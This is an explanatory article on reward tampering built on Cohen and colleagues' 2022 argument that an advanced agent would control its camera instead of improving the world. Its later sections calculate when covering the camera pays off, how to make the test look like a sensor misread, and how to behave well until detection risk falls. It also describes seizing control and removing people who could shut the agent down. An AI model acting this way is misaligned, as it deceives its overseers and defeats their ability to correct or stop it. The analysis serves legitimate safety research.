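# Reward tampering explained through a displayed number: why a learning agent might control what its camera sees

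## What is the displayed-number scenario?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system interferes with the process that produces or carries its reward, the number that its algorithm treats as evidence of what it should maximise. The displayed-number scenario is a thought experiment about why a capable system might do this. A box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera passes that number to the system as reward, and the system picks its actions to make the reward high. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced system of this kind would probably end up controlling what the camera sees instead of improving the world.

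### Reinforcement learning

The scenario belongs to reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto define in the 2018 edition of their textbook as learning to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to find out by trying, and the reward for an action may come only many steps later. Supervised learning is easier in this respect because every example comes with its answer, such as a photograph labelled "dog".

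In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients so as to cure the most. The action was choosing a treatment, and the reward was a cured patient. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse so far may mean one fewer cure, but it is the only way to learn whether that treatment really is worse. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany.

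The agent is the program that chooses actions. It receives observations, such as a camera image or a line of text, and rewards, each of which is a single number. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its world model is its learned account of how those actions lead to observations and rewards. In an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes how an agent can learn such a model through ordinary supervised learning, by fitting a function to a record of what followed its past actions and using it to predict what would follow the actions it might take next. Many working agents have no explicit world model and just shift their policy towards whatever preceded high reward. The 2022 argument concerns agents capable enough to predict and plan, however they do so internally.

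The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts rewards when it chooses an action. A designer can set a hard limit (only the next five rewards count) or use a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come. The quantity the agent tries to maximise from time $t$ is then

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $R$ is a reward. Small changes in $\gamma$ matter a great deal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the next one carries a weight of about 0.00003, so the agent all but ignores it. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the same reward carries a weight of about 0.9. Researchers call an agent with a very short horizon myopic. The agent in the displayed-number scenario has a long one.

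One more distinction does a lot of work in the argument, and chess is the usual way to bring it out. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes what the designer of a chess agent typically supplies: a representation of the board, including whose turn it is and whether the king or rook has already moved, and a reward of 1, −1 or 0 for a win, a loss or a draw. The designer can also supply the rules themselves, so that the program can compute the position that results from any move. It then knows how its world works and only has to find good moves. Cohen thinks "optimal control" might be a better name than reinforcement learning for Go and chess programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero, though he grants that the fit is imperfect, since the rules do not say what the opponent will play. (The programs get round this by playing against themselves.)

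No one can supply the rules of the real world in this way. When the interviewer asked whether the agent in the scenario knows its environment, Cohen replied, "I don't have a program for the real world." So the agent must learn how the world responds to its actions. Whether an agent has to learn this depends on what its designer gives it, which the type of task only partly determines. The abstract of the MuZero paper, which danield quoted in a forum comment, describes a program that learned a model and reached superhuman performance in a range of domains without prior knowledge of how they worked.

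*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a 2006 paper, says that a learning agent's goal is in a sense fixed, since it is always to get as much reward as possible, but that the agent must find out what causes reward. Unlike a chess program with the rules built in, an agent acting in the world has to learn this, and it may reach an answer that its designers did not have in mind.

### The box, the camera and the stored number

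Suppose the box shows 0.62, which means that the world is 62 per cent as good as it could be. A camera photographs the display, and a text-recognition program turns the picture into the number 0.62. A wire carries the number to the computer that runs the agent, where a memory cell stores it and the agent's algorithm reads it as the reward. This chain from the display to the memory cell is the reward channel. Normally the same number passes through every link, so the agent can't tell from its experience whether reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

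The camera makes the chain easy to picture, but the scenario doesn't require one. Cohen told Hear This Idea that one could instead send the agent economic data from a Bloomberg terminal over the internet. In his more lifelike version, which he called perhaps the ultimate example of reinforcement learning, a person at a computer reports how happy they are with the state of the world, and the AI tries to improve the world by that person's standard. There is still a keyboard and a cable between what people care about and the number the agent receives.

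No such box exists. Cohen deliberately assumes that it is always right in order to set aside the choice of measure, which is the subject of most worries about giving goals to machines. If the agent's reward were gross domestic product, it might raise output at the expense of things that people value more, and everyone would blame the measure. Because Cohen's box reports exactly how good the world is, whatever still goes wrong must come from how the reward gets from the box to the agent. He says that an agent convinced that its reward depends entirely on the number on the box would do good things, because raising that number would mean improving the world. He adds that it might still seek power to make sure of the result, but would use that power well.

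A failure that occurs with a perfect measure will presumably also occur with an imperfect one. But by stipulating a perfect measure, the scenario leaves out a second problem that real designers face, which is how to measure what they want. Cohen thinks this problem is the milder of the two. He guesses that an agent that truly maximised a person's satisfaction would at least have to produce a pretty good world.

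According to Cohen, nobody has a clear way to make an agent pursue a goal typed in as text, such as "make the world better", so the scenario uses a number and a camera instead. The program would contain its possible actions, its observations and the string of text, and some procedure would have to use these to choose an action. Cohen does not claim that it is impossible to write a procedure that does what the text means, only that he has seen no convincing proposal. His essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, makes a related point about writing the goal directly into code. The designers would have to know what every sequence of actions and observations implied about the state of the world, and how good that state was, and they don't know this. They can arrange for certain rewards to follow certain events, but any such arrangement has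 physical parts.

Typing instructions to a chatbot now works rather well, but it depends on how the chatbot was trained. As Cohen describes ChatGPT in the interview, the system learned to predict human text and also to favour text that it expected to earn a high reward, based on ratings that the developers had put into the training data. A typed request is one more observation. The system's tendency to act on it comes from human examples and from scores, and to the extent that it comes from scores, a reward channel is still involved.

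### Four names for related failures

Reward hacking, the broadest of these terms, means scoring high in any way the designers did not intend. The standard example, which Cohen mentions, is a boat in a racing video game that goes round collecting targets and never finishes the race. The boat does not tamper with the score counter, which works as built, but the designers attached points to the wrong thing.

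Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the score. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 work for general readers, gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile, and so glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper, meaning that tampering helps it get reward, whether or not anyone designed it to value tampering for its own sake.

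The older term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their own brains. The closest machine equivalent is an agent that writes the highest possible value directly into the memory cell that holds its reward. But people use the term loosely. Cohen and his co-authors apply it to any case where an agent intervenes in the provision of its own reward, including by covering the camera, which makes it nearly a synonym for tampering.

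Goal misgeneralisation is a different mistake. An interviewer on Hear This Idea gives the example of a video-game agent whose true goal is to reach a star that has always been on the right-hand side of the screen. When the star appears somewhere else, the agent still runs to the right. It has learned the wrong goal from data that fitted two goals equally well, and it loses reward as a result, whereas the boat and the agent with the photograph both gain reward. Cohen attributes this to a lack of open-mindedness. A better agent would try one of the two explanations, see what reward it got and adjust, so he expects agents that cannot do this to be limited in their abilities. In the displayed-number scenario, he is worried about an open-minded agent.

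Some researchers prefer the term "specification gaming" to "reward hacking". Cohen dislikes "specification gaming" because it suggests that the designer could have avoided the problem by thinking harder about the specification. That is fair for the boat race, where better-placed points might well have fixed the problem, but the box already reports the right quantity. The agent intervenes in the physical machinery that delivers the reward, and defining the reward more carefully would not prevent that.

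### The argument of 2022

The article came out in *AI Magazine* on 29 August 2022. About a decade earlier, theorists had already described a similar worry using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. Cohen claims that earlier writing on AI risk had missed how well two explanations of reward, the number on the box and the number the camera sees, both fit everything the agent has experienced.

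1. An agent that has to learn where its reward comes from will notice that its past rewards matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw.
2. If it plans well and the test is cheap, it will make the two numbers differ, for instance by putting a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera.
3. The reward will match the paper, so from then on the agent will choose its actions to raise the number the camera sees.
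4. The surest way to keep that number at its maximum far into the future is to take control of the camera and of anything that could disturb it, including people who might switch the agent off.
5. An agent capable enough to win that contest would take the energy and other resources that people need to live.

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen* page, Cohen extends the scenario beyond boxes and cameras to any physical system that people set up to give an agent information about its goal. He assumes that the agent plans over the long term in an unknown environment and that its designers have made no special choices to prevent tampering.

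The article's two abstracts differ slightly in the strength of their claims. In the version on the publisher's page, Cohen and colleagues say that a formal, idealised agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the reward was supposed to report. The version in the British Library's catalogue is more guarded. There they argue, "given a few assumptions", that an advanced agent will face this ambiguity and that the ambiguity will lead it to intervene. This wording is closer to how Cohen presents the argument in his prize essay, where he lists six assumptions and gives the odds that each fails.

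In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to describe an agent that could take over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping people build something more advanced.

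## Why can past experience not tell the agent which number counts?

Cohen calls the agent's two explanations of its past rewards the distal model and the proximal model. Reward equals the number on the box in the distal model, and the number the camera sees in the proximal model. "Distal" means far and "proximal" means near, and he measures the distance from the program that runs the agent.

Cohen told Hear This Idea that there is a whole class of such models. For example, reward could equal the number in the wire or the number in the memory cell, and these models fit the agent's past rewards just as well. He uses the box and the camera because two models are enough to show the difficulty.

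Writers on AI safety had already described this ambiguity in a setting without rewards. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in Arbital's wiki on AI alignment, describes people who want to teach a system what a strawberry is. One user puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and another looks at it and presses a button that marks a positive example. The users mean the strawberry, but "things that come from strawberry farms" would sort the examples just as well, as would "things that make the second user think of a strawberry" or "any chain of events that ends with someone pressing the button". The strawberry is one link in a causal chain, and the examples don't show which link the users meant.

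### Why more data does not help

Let $b_t$ be the number on the box at time $t$, $c_t$ the number the camera sees and $r_t$ the reward. The distal model $M_d$ is the hypothesis that $r_t = b_t$, and the proximal model $M_p$ is the hypothesis that $r_t = c_t$. By Bayes' rule, an agent with a history $h$ should compare them like this:

$$\frac{\Pr(M_d \mid h)}{\Pr(M_p \mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(M_d)}{\Pr(M_p)} \times \frac{\Pr(h \mid M_d)}{\Pr(h \mid M_p)}$$

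The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how much more likely the agent finds the distal model after seeing the history. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which the agent held before it saw anything. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one model predicted the history than the other did.

Suppose the two models agree about everything in the world except where reward comes from. They then predict the agent's other observations equally well, and only the rewards could separate them. After $n$ rewards the likelihood ratio is

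$$\frac{\Pr(h \mid M_d)}{\Pr(h \mid M_p)} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr(r_t \mid b_t, M_d)}{\Pr(r_t \mid c_t, M_p)} = 1^n = 1$$

because $b_t = c_t = r_t$ at every step, so each model gave the actual reward a probability of 1. An agent that started out thinking the distal model 50 times as likely still thinks so after ten rewards, and after ten million.

Learning normally works because wrong hypotheses make wrong predictions. If a rival model gave each actual reward half the probability that the distal model gave it, the rival would fall behind by a factor of about a thousand after ten rewards. The proximal model never falls behind, so more data will not help unless they include a case where the two numbers differ.

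Cohen's one proviso is that nothing very surprising has happened yet. Suppose glare on the display makes the camera see 0.82 when the box shows 0.62. The agent gets a reward of 0.82, but the strict distal model allows only 0.62. If the agent has some other way of knowing what the box showed, this one accident refutes that model. A looser version that allows for occasional faults would only become less likely. Glare can't refute the proximal model, because the reward does come through the camera. The agent could also create such a mismatch on purpose with a sheet of paper.

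Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2022 article that if people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". This is slightly too strong for the camera, since a fault in the wire could make the reward differ from what the camera saw. It does seem right for the reward the agent receives, because the agent can't observe that reward differing from itself.

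### Would the agent think of both models?

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses the agent has already thought of. If the proximal model never occurred to it, the agent would keep treating the box as the source of its reward, and Cohen's concern about its behavior would not apply. His first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person does, so it would think of the proximal model.

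Cohen argues for this with a series of unfamiliar video games, each of which the agent plays 50 times. To do very well in the series, the agent can't use most of its runs on blind trial and error. It has to guess what might bring reward in each game, check its guesses in the first few runs, and use the remaining runs to collect as much reward as it can. Experience with earlier games helps it guess, for example, that a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin. Occasionally, one explanation is so much better than the rest that the agent doesn't need to check it. But Cohen expects that the agent will often be unsure what it is supposed to do, and he thinks some difficult and valuable work outside games is like this too.

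Cohen argues that evolving a policy instead of designing one would not avoid this problem. Developers could mutate a policy at random and keep the versions that score well, without building in any reasoning about reward. But to score well in a new game, the resulting policy would still have to work out, while acting, what it needs to accomplish.

Some theory supports his view. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can reach, the more accurate the model has to be. It is therefore hard to believe that a very capable agent would have no idea how its surroundings work. But an agent could know how a camera works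 without suspecting that its reward depends on the camera.

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt is more relevant. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that an agent that keeps choosing well when someone intervenes on its environment in various ways must have learned the causal structure of everything that affects its utility, the measure of how good its choices are. If that measure is the reward as received, the structure includes the camera and the wire. But the theorem requires an agent to have learned a link only if the agent copes well with changes to that link, and the designers of the box presumably never let anyone interfere with the camera during training. So the theorem shows that some agents must understand their reward channel, but not that this one must.

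The video-game argument has a similar gap, because a player can wonder whether coins or keys bring points without wondering about the part of the console that stores the score. Cohen's assumption that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses fills this gap. Nearly anyone who hears about the box and the camera can see that the number that counts could be the one on the box or the one the camera sees, and it would be strange if an agent far more capable than its designers could not. The assumption is therefore most secure for an agent that knows it is seeing the world through a camera, and much less secure for one that has only ever received pixels.

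### How strongly could the agent favour the box?

Because the likelihoods cancel, the agent's relative confidence in the two models depends only on its prior odds. These come from its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Cohen's third assumption is that the agent does not initially consider the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the article for The Conversation, describes this condition as the agent lacking "strong innate convictions" about what the article calls minor details of the world.

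Cohen does not think this assumption always holds. He gives the example of an agent that plays chess on a computer. It could believe that it gets reward for winning, or that it is on Earth and gets reward when the computer simulating the chess game evaluates the game as won. The second belief is more accurate, but the first is simpler, because it involves only the rules of chess and not a planet and a computer. Cohen therefore expects a rational agent to take the first for granted and spend no time on the question. The question would also be hard to investigate, because the agent can only move pieces and would have to use those moves to communicate with the people watching.

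A common way to make "simpler" exact is to give each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its shortest description in bits. If the distal model takes $\ell_d$ bits and the proximal model takes $\ell_p$, the prior odds are

$$\frac{\Pr(M_d)}{\Pr(M_p)} = 2^{\,\ell_p - \ell_d}$$

Every extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior. If the proximal model is 3 bits longer, the initial odds against it are 8 to 1, which is close enough to justify a test that takes little effort. If it is 30 bits longer, the odds are about a billion to 1. For the chess agent the difference would be far larger, since the proximal model would have to describe most of a world that the agent otherwise has no use for.

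The agent in the displayed-number scenario already models the outside world. Cohen argues that an agent whose work requires it to understand computers, cameras and other infrastructure must represent these things anyway, so adding that reward depends on what the camera sees makes its model only slightly more complex. Suppose its world model contains a million quantities that reward might equal. Picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million, so "the number on the box" and "the number the camera sees" each take about 20 bits. Real learning systems don't count bits like this, and nobody can read off a neural network's prior odds for two hypotheses about its reward. Still, the comparison shows why the chess example doesn't carry over. It also suggests that chess is safe because the agent is narrow, since a chess player built on top of a system that had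 read a great deal about computers would already have a model of the outside world.

The bias might even favour the camera's picture, because the picture is among the agent's own observations, whereas the agent has to infer the box. A learner could predict every reward from the picture without representing a box. *Environmental goals*, another entry from the same wiki, warns about this kind of toy experiment. If a sense percept always matches the intended goal, an agent that seems to have learned the goal may have learned only to optimise the percept, and the two would stop matching once the agent optimised hard enough.

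A bias towards the wrong link in the chain would not help much either. Cohen imagines a chatbot assistant that is completely convinced its reward consists in hearing its user say things like "perfect, that's great". This is an enormous inductive bias, but the assistant may still be quite open-minded about what could cause it to hear those words, and one possible cause is interference with the microphone. An inductive bias can protect people only if it favours something the agent can't produce by interfering with its own inputs.

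### Adding a second camera

An engineer's natural response is to add sensors. Philosophers have already worked through a version of this idea in discussing the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind that is the source of Cohen's two terms. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem with a snake. Light from the snake makes a snake-shaped pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a state in the brain. We want to say that this state is about the snake, but the pattern causes it just as reliably, so we have to explain why the state isn't about the pattern.

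The philosopher Fred Dretske asked the same question about a much simpler creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little of the oxygen they must avoid. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets may have wrongly indicated that the sediment lay upwards, or they may have correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case there was no error. The bacterium has only one way of detecting the sediment, so anything in it that indicates the sediment also indicates the field.

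Giving the bacterium a light sensor as well does not rule out the nearer candidate, which becomes "local magnetic north or reduced light". Similarly, if the agent has two cameras and its reward is the average of their readings, the proximal model becomes "reward equals the average of what the two cameras see". While both cameras work and nothing blocks them, this model fits as well as the distal model does, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. The extra camera can only change the prior odds, by making the proximal model longer.

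A preference for simple hypotheses could help the agent. Garson discusses Peter Schulte's proposal that a perceptual state is about its "least disjunctive" normal cause, which favours one snake over a long list of retinal patterns. Garson finds this ad hoc as a theory of what mental states are about. His objection doesn't apply to a learning agent, because a learner may prefer short hypotheses whether or not a philosopher can justify the preference. If such a learner has twenty cameras of different makes and angles, a model that lists them all will be longer than one that refers only to "the number on the box".

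Dretske's own answer was that some creatures keep learning new signs of the same thing. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and later learns their smell, so no fixed list of nearby signals covers what its "rattlesnake" state responds to. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies and stops learning. Designers could imitate this kind of learning by replacing the cameras with new kinds of sensor from time to time. Each replacement would give the agent evidence for the distal model, because that model would predict the next reward correctly while a model tied to the old cameras could not predict it.

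Reward is a single number, so however many sensors the designers install, something has to combine the readings and write the result into the memory cell. The hypothesis "reward equals the number in the memory cell" is as short with fifty sensors as with one, and it still fits the agent's experience whenever a sensor is replaced. For an agent that understands its own hardware, adding cameras makes the camera model less plausible but leaves the memory-cell hypothesis as plausible as before.

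The agent is also worse placed than an animal in one respect. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a frog's visual state represents food, rather than the light reflected from food, because only food has ever fed a frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether her answer excludes the light, since a frog can't catch what it can't see. The agent's only counterpart to being fed is receiving reward, and a 1 written on a piece of paper also produces reward.

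### Marking false numbers with a button

An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested a more direct fix. During training, the designers could hold sheets of paper with false numbers in front of the camera and tell the agent that these don't count. The training data would then include cases where the number on the box differs from the one the camera sees, which seems to address the equal-likelihood argument.

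Cohen asks how the designers would tell the agent which number counts. Suppose they press a button that sends the computer a signal meaning "this is not your reward". The distal model stays the same, but the proximal model needs an exception: reward equals the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. While someone is pressing it, the model can predict almost any value, because the agent gets no reward then to check the prediction against. Zero would be a simple choice. With this exception, the proximal model is more complicated but still fits the new data as well as the distal model does.

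An agent that adopted the patched model would have a reason to cover the camera and a further reason to keep people away from the button. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* raises a similar problem in an example about strawberries. The designers in that example have a third user press an override button whenever someone shows the system a fake, and the worry is that the system will model this user too and then manipulate or bypass them. *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* argues more generally that people who teach by example are in a sense hoping that the AI isn't smart enough to find the true explanation of the examples, which is that humans picked them. The same goes for examples that humans rejected. The true explanation of the false numbers is that somebody pressed a button, and a more capable agent is more likely to find that explanation.

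But Cohen grants that moves like this might let the designers raise the relative complexity of the proximal model as far as they liked, until the agent had such a huge inductive bias against it that it never considered it. He would like people to find out whether such approaches are reasonable. When the other interviewer proposed tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, Cohen pointed out that these make it harder to interfere with the channel, which he thinks is already hard, whereas the button is meant to obscure how the channel works.

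By the rough count above, his concession is quite large. If it takes about 20 bits to pick out the button among a million quantities, the patch lowers the proximal model's prior probability by a factor of about a million, and a second, unrelated button would lower it by another factor of a million. Part of this penalty applies to the distal model too, because any good world model has to describe what the buttons do to the agent's inputs. The larger difficulty is again the memory cell. If pressing the button keeps a false number from counting as reward, it does so by changing what the machine stores, so the hypothesis that reward equals the stored number needs no patch.

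The designers could also supply the correct number themselves. Suppose they hold up a sheet that reads 0.90 while the box shows 0.62, and type 0.62 into the computer as the agent's reward. This refutes the plain camera model and is consistent with the distal model. But the typed number travels through a keyboard and a cable to the same memory cell, so the result also fits the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number that cell holds. To make the agent disregard this hypothesis, the designers would need an inductive bias that they can't create by sending more rewards, however carefully they choose them.

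## Why would the agent test the two possibilities, and what would it find?

Cohen expects an agent that thinks either model could be true to find out which one is, if it can do so easily, before simply acting on the likelier one. An interviewer on Hear This Idea gives a harmless example, suggesting that the chatbot assistants users rate highest will probably be the ones that ask what the user means before they start work. The question takes a few seconds and may save an hour on the wrong job.

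The value of information is what such a question is worth. It is the reward the agent expects if it learns the answer before choosing what to do, minus the reward it expects if it has to choose without the answer:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a, x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a]$$

Here $a$ is a course of action, $x$ is the result of the test and $G$ is the total future reward. The value of the information is never negative, because the agent can ignore the result. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. A rational agent runs a test when this value exceeds the reward it would give up by testing.

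The agent may therefore have good reason to check a hypothesis it thinks is probably false. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that an agent reasoning under uncertainty has to consider what may happen as well as what is most likely, since some possible outcomes are much worse than others. The same reasoning applies to outcomes that are much better.

### The sheet of paper

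Suppose the box shows 0.6. The agent writes a 1 on a sheet of paper and puts it between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1, so one reward is enough to tell them apart.

To see when this is worth doing, take some invented numbers. Honest work on improving the world earns 0.6 a step. If the proximal model is true, a covered camera earns 1 a step, which is 0.4 more. The agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.01. The test takes one step, so it costs at most the 0.6 that the agent would have earned by working. If $N$ steps remain afterwards, testing pays when

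$$0.01 \times 0.4 \times N > 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } N > 150$$

At one reward a second, 150 steps take two and a half minutes. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that works honestly earns 600, while one that knew which model was true could expect 604. Knowing this adds 4 to the expected reward, well above the 0.6 the agent gives up to run the test, even though it is 99 per cent sure that the test will show nothing useful.

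If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, which is roughly what a 30-bit difference in complexity would imply, it needs 1.5 billion remaining steps for the test to be worthwhile. At one reward a second, that is about 48 years. In Cohen's example of a pointless test, one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other, and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. A short horizon alone may not make the test pointless. With the numbers above, an agent that counts only its next five rewards would still run the test if it gave the proximal model a probability of more than 0.3.

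A discount rate works much like a limit on the number of steps. All the steps after the test together count as much as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ undiscounted steps, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 999 at $\gamma = 0.999$. An agent with the lower $\gamma$ would leave the camera alone, while one with the higher $\gamma$ would test it.

The agent has less reason to run the test if honest work already earns a high reward. If honest work earned 0.95 a step, covering the camera could add only 0.05 a step, and the agent would give up as much as 0.95 to run the test. It would then need more than 1,900 remaining steps for the test to be worthwhile.

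The agent's choice resembles Thompson's problem of choosing between two treatments. Honest work corresponds to the treatment with a known success rate, and covering the camera corresponds to the untested one.

### Would an advanced agent plan like this?

Cohen's second assumption is that a very advanced agent is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty and to understand the value of information. He told Hear This Idea that he has designed an agent for which this assumption fails, and he thinks that agent could be safe for this very reason. When an interviewer asked whether the assumption simply followed from the agent's ability to form hypotheses, Cohen gave this counterexample as his reason for including it. But he had to design that agent deliberately, and he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

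Some experimental evidence suggests that planning in order to learn helps agents. In the simulations of *Sophisticated Learning* (2023), agents foraged on a 10×10 grid where resources moved with the seasons, so they had to divide their time between harvesting and finding out where to harvest. In early trials, agents that planned ahead to learn survived 8.2 per cent longer on average than agents with a similar planner that lacked this feature, and 35 per cent longer than agents using a standard Bayesian form of reinforcement learning. The agents with the similar planner eventually did equally well.

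A 10×10 grid is much simpler than a world with cameras in it. Still, Cohen's series of unfamiliar video games would reward faster learning. Developers who want agents that adapt quickly to new tasks will presumably select for this kind of planning, even if they don't know about the value of information.

Richens and colleagues point to growing evidence that agents trained without an explicit world model can learn one anyway, and may learn to plan with it. So if an agent's source code contains no planner, that is only weak evidence that the trained agent doesn't plan.

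An agent that didn't plan would have a much harder time discovering the trick with the paper. It would have to cover the camera by accident and then repeat whatever had preceded a high reward. But most accidents would put a hand or a blank sheet in front of the lens. If the text-recognition program then returned zero, the agent would learn to keep the lens clear. The agent would need some understanding of the setup to see that a sheet with a 1 on it might earn more reward than a blank one.

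At the other extreme, some theoretical agents would run the test without considering whether it was worthwhile. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in whatever environment they face. It proves that such agents must "try everything" infinitely often, which would include covering the camera and doing anything that might destroy them. It also shows that if the guarantee takes its stronger form and the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. For an advanced agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities too.

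An agent that has to survive in the real world therefore can't test everything. It has to decide which tests are worth the risk, as Cohen assumes it will, and it might decide that this one isn't.

### The risk of being caught

Cohen's fourth assumption is that the agent loses relatively little by testing. He told Hear This Idea that this is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent can usually find a way to test without losing much. An agent doing useful work in the world has far more ways to experiment than the chess agent does. Cohen's main exception is an agent with a short horizon, because a test takes up a larger share of the time it plans for.

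Placing a sheet of paper takes little effort, but The Conversation article words the condition differently, in terms of risk. The agent should test both possibilities "if that can be done without risking much reward", and somebody might see it place the paper and switch it off. Later in the interview, Cohen argues that an agent that openly changed its own code would run a real risk of shutdown, making this a poor long-term strategy for getting reward. An agent that openly tampered with its camera as an experiment would run a similar risk.

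Let $d$ be the probability that the test leads people to shut the agent down for good, after which it gets no reward. Before the test, the agent could count on 0.6 a step from honest work. If it survives the test, it can expect 0.604 a step on average. Testing now pays only when

$$N \times \big[\,0.604\,(1-d) - 0.6\,\big] > 0.6$$

The quantity in square brackets is positive only if $d$ is below $0.004/0.604$, or about 0.66 per cent. Above that, testing is never worthwhile, however many steps remain, because each extra step adds more to the expected loss from shutdown than to the expected gain from the camera. Slightly below it, testing is worthwhile only if many steps remain. At $d$ = 0.5 per cent, the agent needs about 610 remaining steps instead of 150.

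| Probability the agent gives the proximal model | Remaining steps above which a risk-free test pays | Shutdown risk above which testing never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 15 | 1 in 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 150 | about 1 in 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | about 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 billion | about 1 in 1.5 billion |

This weakens the assumption that the agent loses little by testing more than Cohen's remarks suggest. A long horizon makes the effort of a test trivial, but not the risk of shutdown. An agent that finds the two models about equally plausible would accept quite a large risk. If it is 99.9 per cent sure of the distal model, it needs a test that almost certainly won't get it shut down, and it may not find one under close supervision.

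But people might react less drastically. Suppose they just take the paper away, stop the agent from doing it again and let it go back to work at 0.6 a step. The agent has then lost one step and an opportunity. Even if it expects this response nine times out of ten, the test is worthwhile once more than 1,500 steps remain. The permanent loss of future reward is what deters the agent in the example, so a developer who treats tampering as a routine bug to patch provides very little deterrence.

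The agent could also make the test harder to notice. If the camera and the text-recognition program are precise enough, a sheet showing 0.61 separates the models as well as one showing 1, and anyone checking the records would probably assume the program had misread a digit. The agent could also leave the camera alone and wait for glare on the display, which takes no effort and carries no risk of shutdown.

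The agent may do better to wait before testing. Suppose a million steps remain and a test now would carry a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, but after 1,000 more steps the agent will have found a way to cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. Testing now has a negative expected value, while testing later has an expected value of about 3,400, and the agent loses almost nothing by working honestly until then. People watching would see 1,000 steps of good behaviour, which would be poor evidence that the agent had no interest in controlling the camera.

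### Could the agent run the test in its head?

An agent might instead use its own world model to imagine covering the camera, which would be even safer. In a different part of the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen mentions that a training algorithm with a learned world model can generate hypothetical data about what various actions would lead to, and so prepare a policy for situations that have rarely come up.

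The agent can't learn which model is right by imagining the paper, because the reward it imagines depends on the model it assumes. It will imagine a reward of 0.6 if it assumes the distal model and 1 if it assumes the proximal model. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a post about agents that plan with a learned model, stresses that such an agent can't query the true reward function about hypothetical situations and can learn about it only by seeing what it does. The post's example is a person who expects not to enjoy a film a second time and then likes it even better.

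The agent can still use imagination to plan the test. It could work out where to stand, how long the paper needs to stay up and who is likely to be watching, and then run the real test once, when $d$ is as low as it can get. It could also find the answer without any test if it came across the wiring diagram or the code that reads the camera. For an agent that reads a lot about computers, this method might have the least downside, and nobody would see anything unusual.

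### What one test would show

The reward will match the paper, which refutes the strict distal model just as glare would. Suppose the agent holds the looser version that allows for occasional faults, and that this version leaves a 0.001 chance of some fault making the reward match the paper anyway. The proximal model gives this result a probability of 1. If the agent began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the box, then afterwards

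$$\frac{\Pr(M_d \mid \text{result})}{\Pr(M_p \mid \text{result})} = \frac{99}{1} \times \frac{0.001}{1} = 0.099$$

which gives the proximal model a probability of about 91 per cent. If the agent repeats the test with a different number on the paper and gets the same kind of result, the odds fall to 0.000099, and the proximal model reaches 99.99 per cent.

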